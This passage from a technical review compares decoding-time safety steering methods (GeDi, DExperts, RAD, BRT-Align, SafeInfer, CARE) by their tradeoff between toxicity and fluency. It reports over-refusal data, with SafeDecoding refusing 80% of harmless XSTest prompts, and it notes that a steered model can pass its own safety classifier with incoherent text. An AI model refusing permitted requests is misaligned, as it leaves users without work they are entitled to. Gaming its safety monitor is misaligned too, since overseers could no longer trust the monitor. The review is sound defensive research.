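Pandya and colleagues blend in the base model's logits so that ReGuard's advice stays readable, but they don't measure how readable it is. They cite sample messages as evidence that the text is coherent. The driving results add only indirect evidence, because the simulated driver is another Llama model and might act on a message that a person would find garbled. Researchers have measured loss of readability more carefully for other steering methods, most of which are designed to keep a model from producing toxic language.

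### What the measures leave out

Six measures are common, and each has its own weakness:

| Measure | What it records | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How predictable the text is to a second language model | Repetitive text scores well |
| Distinct word sequences | The share of short word sequences that aren't repeats | Random words score well |
| Similarity of prompt and response | How close the two are in a model's numerical representation | Echoing the prompt scores well |
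| KL divergence from the base model | How far steering moved the token probabilities | An improvement counts the same as damage |
| Win rate | How often a judge prefers one method's text to another's | The size of the difference doesn't count |
| Refusal of harmless requests | How often the model declines something it should do | A nonsensical answer counts as a success |

Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities that the second model gives to the tokens of the finished text. If it gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity would be 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely choices each time. Lower values usually mean more fluent text, but one extreme text can make an average misleading. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 25 and one has a perplexity of 10,000, the average is about 125.

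Repetitive text scores well on perplexity but poorly on the share of its word sequences that are distinct. "Steer left steer left steer left" contains five word pairs but only two different ones, so it scores 40%. A random list of different words would score 100%. Researchers therefore tend to report the two measures together, though a text can do well on both and still be useless as an answer.

### Toxicity against perplexity

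*GeDi* (2020) steers the base model with a small language model trained to generate both toxic and harmless text. For each possible next token, GeDi compares the token's probability in the two kinds of text and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that the text is harmless. It then uses this result to reweight the base model's next-token probabilities. Models trained only to generate text tend to be weaker classifiers, so GeDi trains the small model with a classification loss as well as the usual language-modelling loss.

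Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two models: an expert trained on harmless comments and an anti-expert trained on toxic ones. Their rule adds the difference between the two to the base model's logits:

P = softmax[ base logits + α · (expert logits − anti-expert logits) ]

With α at 2, a token whose logit is 1 higher under the expert than under the anti-expert has its odds multiplied by 7.4 relative to a token that has equal logits under both. DExperts restricts the choices to the base model's top-p set before adding the difference, so an absurd token that this step removes can't return, however much higher its logit is under the expert. ReGuard's blending formula doesn't include this limit.

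For the test, GPT-2 Large continued 10,000 harmless openings from RealToxicityPrompts, 25 times each. Perspective API scored the toxicity, and the larger GPT-2 XL supplied the perplexity:

| | Openings with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
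| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

GeDi more than halved toxicity but more than doubled perplexity. DExperts did better on both measures. It needed both the expert and the anti-expert, because steering away from toxic text without also steering towards a harmless model made the output less fluent and more repetitive. Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare texts from 120 of the openings. These readers found DExperts about as fluent as unsteered GPT-2, so the rise in perplexity from 25.5 to 32.4 apparently made little difference to them.

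*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD; Deng and Raffel, 2023) returns to a single scorer, a small reward model that rates the text from 0 to 1 with each of the base model's k most likely next tokens added. RAD adds β times the rating to that token's logit, which is ReGuard's blending rule at T = 1, limited to those k tokens. Deng and Raffel trained the reward model on two million comments that people had rated for toxicity, and it predicts the rating of the whole text from any unfinished version.

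They measured the effect of the blending weight directly. With GPT-2 Large and k at 20, the results were:

| β | Openings with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.6% | 12.5 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 1.4% | 13.1 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.2% | 15.9 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.1% | 20.0 | 0.76 |

Raising β from 10 to 100 removed most of the remaining toxicity and increased perplexity by 9%. Raising it from 100 to 300 reduced toxicity by another 0.4 percentage points but increased perplexity by 46%. A developer would have little reason to go beyond 100 here. That number depends on the reward model's scale, so ReGuard's weight of 38 could fall anywhere on its own toxicity-perplexity tradeoff.

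How much steering reduces fluency also depends on the task. In another experiment, RAD had to produce positive continuations of openings that GPT-2 had always continued with negative text. Raising β from 10 to 60 increased the share of positive continuations from 20% to 53%, but also almost doubled perplexity, from 12.9 to 25.1. Most continuations of a harmless opening are already harmless, so avoiding toxicity takes only small changes, whereas reversing the sentiment goes against most of what the base model would write. ReGuard's task with the driver who heeds only urgent advice may be closer to the sentiment test, because the unmodified model often failed to find wording that worked.

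Deng and Raffel then used the same reward model to steer LLaMA 65B. At β = 100, the share of openings with a toxic continuation fell from 21.5% to 8.1%, a much smaller reduction than for GPT-2 Large. They suggest that the different tokenisers were responsible, because the reward model was trained on text split by GPT-2's tokeniser and LLaMA's splits text differently, which distorted the ratings. Fluency fell only slightly, with perplexity rising from 10.4 to 12.3.

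### Why the published numbers don't line up

RAD's perplexity of 13.7 at β = 100 isn't directly comparable with the 32.4 that Deng and Raffel list for DExperts in the same table, because the two methods sampled from different sets of tokens. RAD drew from the 20 most likely tokens, while DExperts drew from a top-p set with p = 0.9, which can be much larger. When Deng and Raffel raised RAD's cutoff from 20 tokens to 50, its perplexity at β = 10 rose from 12.5 to 16.9, a bigger increase than they got by raising β from 10 to 200.

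The unsteered GPT-2 Large also has different perplexities in the two papers, 25.5 in the DExperts results and 11.3 in the RAD results. Relative to the unsteered model in its own paper, RAD at β = 100 raised perplexity by 21%, to 13.7, and DExperts raised it by 27%, to 32.4. These increases are much closer to each other than the raw perplexities are.

Toxicity scores also shift because Perspective API changes over time, so Deng and Raffel rescored the older methods' texts in 2023. GeDi's toxicity rate fell from 21.7% to 5.5%, and DExperts' rate fell from 12.8% to 2.1%. The texts were almost certainly the same, because their perplexities match the 2021 figures to two decimal places. Toxicity rates scored in different years therefore can't be compared.

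Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) provide a fairer comparison in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*. They reran DExperts with k set to 20 on 1,000 openings and compared it with their own version of RAD across a range of weights. At the same toxicity, their version of RAD produced more fluent text than DExperts.

Their main change was to reduce computation. RAD has to run its reward model on every candidate token, whereas their version scores all candidates in one pass, as ReGuard does. Like the dueling network that Han and colleagues tried, it has a shared rating and an adjustment for each token. During training, they also pushed the adjustments for randomly chosen tokens towards zero. Without this step, toxicity fell about as much but the text was slightly less fluent. This result is relevant to ReGuard because its training never directly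 corrects the Q-values of tokens outside the top-p set.

In theory, scoring in one pass restricts which scores a model can represent. If the scores for every text and token are arranged in a table, the table's rank (the number of independent patterns needed to rebuild it) can't exceed the width of the model's hidden state. Troshin and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows some combinations of first name and surname and blocks others. With enough names, a one-pass model can't represent the rule exactly, but a model that reads each full name can. The toxicity and sentiment data needed a rank below the limit, so the one-pass model lost little. Nobody has reported the same check for safety values based on distances or budgets.

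They also measured MAUVE, which compares the distribution of steered texts with that of unsteered ones and approaches 1 when the two are alike. With k = 20, a version trained to copy RAD's ratings scored 0.96 at β = 10 and 0.95 at β = 100, but 0.75 at β = 300. Like perplexity, MAUVE changes little over a wide range of weights and then worsens sharply.

Comparing methods at the same weight can also be misleading. At β = 100, the version that copied RAD's ratings had a toxic share of 1.9% and a perplexity of 12.7, while a version trained directly on the human ratings had a toxic share of 0.4% and a perplexity of 14.8. The second version steered harder at that weight, so the full curve of perplexity against toxicity is needed to tell which version loses less fluency at a given level of toxicity.

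### A min-based safety value on open text

RAD predicts a rating for the whole text, whereas ReGuard predicts the lowest margin along the way. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) reports the closest test of a lowest-margin value on ordinary text. Its system, BRT-Align, is named after the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure will follow.

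The margin is 0.5 minus the probability that the text so far is offensive, according to a classifier trained on tweets. It is positive for harmless text and negative once the classifier considers offence more likely than not. The value then follows the discounted safety equation, with γ at 0.99:

V(z) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(z) + γ · min{ ℓ(z), V(z′) }

The hidden state z is the list of numbers that the language model computes internally for the latest token, and z′ is the hidden state one token later. The equation assumes that the base model will continue unaided and always pick its most likely token, so V is a base-policy value for a safety margin. ReGuard's equation instead takes a maximum over actions.

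BRT-Align intervenes only when V is at or below a threshold. It then tries random changes to the hidden state, up to a maximum size, and keeps the one with the highest value. The language model continues from the altered state. This is the switching rule of a safety filter, but BRT-Align never adds anything to the logits, so its results can't show how well blending works.

As a monitor for Llama2-7b, BRT-Align correctly classified 98% of the texts that would end up offensive and 75% of those that wouldn't. RE-Control, an earlier method that predicts the safety of the finished text, recognised almost none of the unsafe ones. A third method, SAP, flagged nearly every text.

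A 25% false alarm rate matters because most texts are safe, and each false alarm changes a safe text. On the BeaverTails test prompts, about 14% of Llama2-7b's texts were offensive. If the monitor's rates held there, it would correctly flag 139 of every 1,000 texts and wrongly flag 215, so about 61% of its alarms would be false.

Karnik and Bansal also trained a simpler version of the value on the final label alone, without the minimum. It recognised 96% of unsafe texts and 84% of safe ones. The version with the minimum raised its first correct alarm earlier for all five language models tested. For Qwen2-1.5B, that alarm came at about token 8 on average, instead of token 14. Carrying the lowest margin backwards evidently gives earlier warnings but more false ones.

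For the main steering test, they took prompts that had led to offensive text without steering:

| Model | Safe: RE-Control | Safe: BRT-Align | Coherence: RE-Control | Coherence: BRT-Align | Diversity: RE-Control | Diversity: BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 33.4% | 84.8% | 0.564 | 0.466 | 0.200 | 0.355 |
| Llama2-7b | 48.4% | 73.1% | 0.602 | 0.523 | 0.172 | 0.197 |
| Ministral-8B | 38.0% | 69.4% | 0.558 | 0.416 | 0.501 | 0.422 |
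| Falcon-7B | 16.9% | 54.0% | 0.596 | 0.564 | 0.562 | 0.546 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.4% | 67.4% | 0.528 | 0.487 | 0.358 | 0.348 |

Coherence is the similarity between the prompt and the response. Diversity is the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are distinct within a single response. The diversity figures for DExperts and RAD are based on repeats across 25 continuations, so they aren't comparable with these.

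BRT-Align made far more texts safe than RE-Control did, but coherence fell for every model. Some of that fall may be desirable, because a response that moves away from the subject of an offensive prompt becomes less similar to the prompt. Diversity rose for Qwen2-1.5B, but three of the five models became slightly more repetitive than under RE-Control.

The simpler version gives a better comparison for judging how much the minimum adds to safety, because it differs from the full version mainly in how the value is trained. For Qwen2-1.5B, it made 84.7% of the texts safe, against 84.8% with the minimum. The difference was under 7 points for three of the other models and large only for Falcon-7B, at 28.6% against 54.0%. RE-Control also had disadvantages. It came without settings for these models, so Karnik and Bansal had to search for them, and its results varied widely between training runs.

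There are stronger reasons for caution about the safety rates. The same classifier defined the margin and scored the results, so BRT-Align could score well by producing text that the classifier wrongly accepts. The researchers also chose the steering strength using scores on the BeaverTails test set, one of the three sets averaged in the final results.

One sample response from BRT-Align shows what the classifier can miss. The prompt was an unfinished sentence asking how the reader would feel, and Llama2-7b continued it with a disturbing question about a child. With BRT-Align, the model wrote "you feel if you were in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm?" and then said it would be cold but amazed by the beauty of the snow. The response is inoffensive and has little repetition, but it makes little sense. In another sample, unsteered Qwen2-1.5B agreed with a claim that the Holocaust is a myth. The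 steered version said the Holocaust was real, but its sentences were so garbled that a reader might struggle to follow them.

The size of the changes to the hidden state may explain some of this. Karnik and Bansal describe their filter's changes as minimal, and the filter does act selectively. But when it acts on Qwen2-1.5B, they allow changes with a length of up to 100, while the longest hidden state they measured at that layer had a length of 80.

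### The same system on all prompts

Karnik and Bansal also ran BRT-Align on safe and unsafe prompts together, with an unsteered baseline. This is a better guide to everyday use, though it comes from a single training run:

| Model | Safe: unsteered | Safe: BRT-Align | Coherence: unsteered | Coherence: BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 92.0% | 96.8% | 0.545 | 0.518 |
| Llama2-7b | 90.1% | 95.9% | 0.617 | 0.605 |
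| Ministral-8B | 92.5% | 96.6% | 0.551 | 0.542 |
| Falcon-7B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 0.421 | 0.423 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.1% | 98.3% | 0.403 | 0.404 |

The loss of coherence is small here because the filter leaves many texts unchanged. The gain in safety is also smaller than the earlier test suggests. For Qwen2-1.5B, 8% of the unsteered texts were unsafe. If steering fixed 85% of them and did no harm elsewhere, only 1.2% of texts would be unsafe, but the actual figure is 3.2%. The same gap appears for all five models. Averaging over datasets with different failure rates could explain part of it, but BRT-Align probably also made some safe texts offensive.

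### Refusing harmless requests

*SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) tested both safety and whether a chatbot still does what its user asks, which none of the measures so far covers. The method first adds a vector, computed from examples of safe answers to harmful questions, to the model's hidden state. It then adjusts the token scores using a second model, fine-tuned to give harmful answers. Like the anti-expert in DExperts, this model is used to identify tokens to avoid. For each token, the method takes the higher of the two models' probabilities, rescales the results and subtracts 99% of them from the original model's scores.

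They compared SafeInfer with SafeDecoding, an earlier method that raises the probability of tokens that begin a safety warning. All three columns below use Llama-2-7b-chat and the same tests, so they are like for like:

| | Unsteered | SafeDecoding | SafeInfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, AdvBench | 20.0% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | 49.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts, XSTest | 17.8% | 80.3% | 20.1% |
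| Knowledge questions, MMLU | 46.9% | 45.7% | 46.5% |
| School mathematics, GSM8K | 22.3% | 22.0% | 22.1% |

(The paper's text defines the XSTest figure as the share of full compliance, presumably a slip for refusal, since it treats a high figure as a fault.)

SafeDecoding refused 80% of the prompts in XSTest, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones, yet its scores on knowledge and mathematics barely changed. That refusal rate doesn't apply to ordinary requests, but it shows that exam-question benchmarks can't replace a test of over-refusal.

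SafeInfer raised refusals of harmless prompts by only 2.3 points on Llama-2 and left them at 5.2% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. But it was less effective on Mistral, which still gave harmful answers to 21.5% of AdvBench prompts and 34.6% of HEx-PHI prompts. Banerjee and colleagues also report a harmful-answer rate of 1.1% on HarmEval with the same Llama-2 model. This is weaker evidence than the AdvBench result because they built HarmEval themselves and took both the safe examples and the harmful model's training questions from it.

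Increasing the weight on the safety vector didn't always make Llama-2 safer. With weights above 0.5, the model refused more harmless prompts and also gave slightly more harmful answers.

Over-refusal remained a problem in 2026. ALIGNBEAM roughly doubled Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, and value-filtered decoding became somewhat less helpful as its threshold rose. These results come from different models and prompts than SafeInfer's, so they can't be used to rank the three methods.

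Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, try to reduce the cost by intervening less often and by changing how the model recovers. A guard model watches the text as the language model writes it, and a buffer holds back the latest tokens before the user sees them. If the guard detects something unsafe, the system:

1. deletes the text back to an earlier point;
2. has the language model write a short critique of what it had produced;
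3. adds the critique to the context and lets the model continue.

*CARE* bases this design on a pilot study in which applying the same safety intervention everywhere worked poorly. ReGuard's β is similarly fixed throughout each message. Hu and colleagues report a low rate of harmful responses, high response quality, and a better balance between the two than earlier methods.

This plausibly protects fluency because the language model generates text from its own distribution after the critique, so a badly estimated value can't push an absurd token to the top. But the method relies on the model identifying and correcting its mistake, which a one-billion-parameter model may not manage. Writing the critique and replacing the deleted text also takes extra time.

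Rollback would fit ReGuard's advice task quite well, because the simulated driver sees the message only once it is complete and the car stands still while the model writes. A real car would keep moving, and at 10 metres per second, each second spent on a critique would leave 10 metres less for turning.
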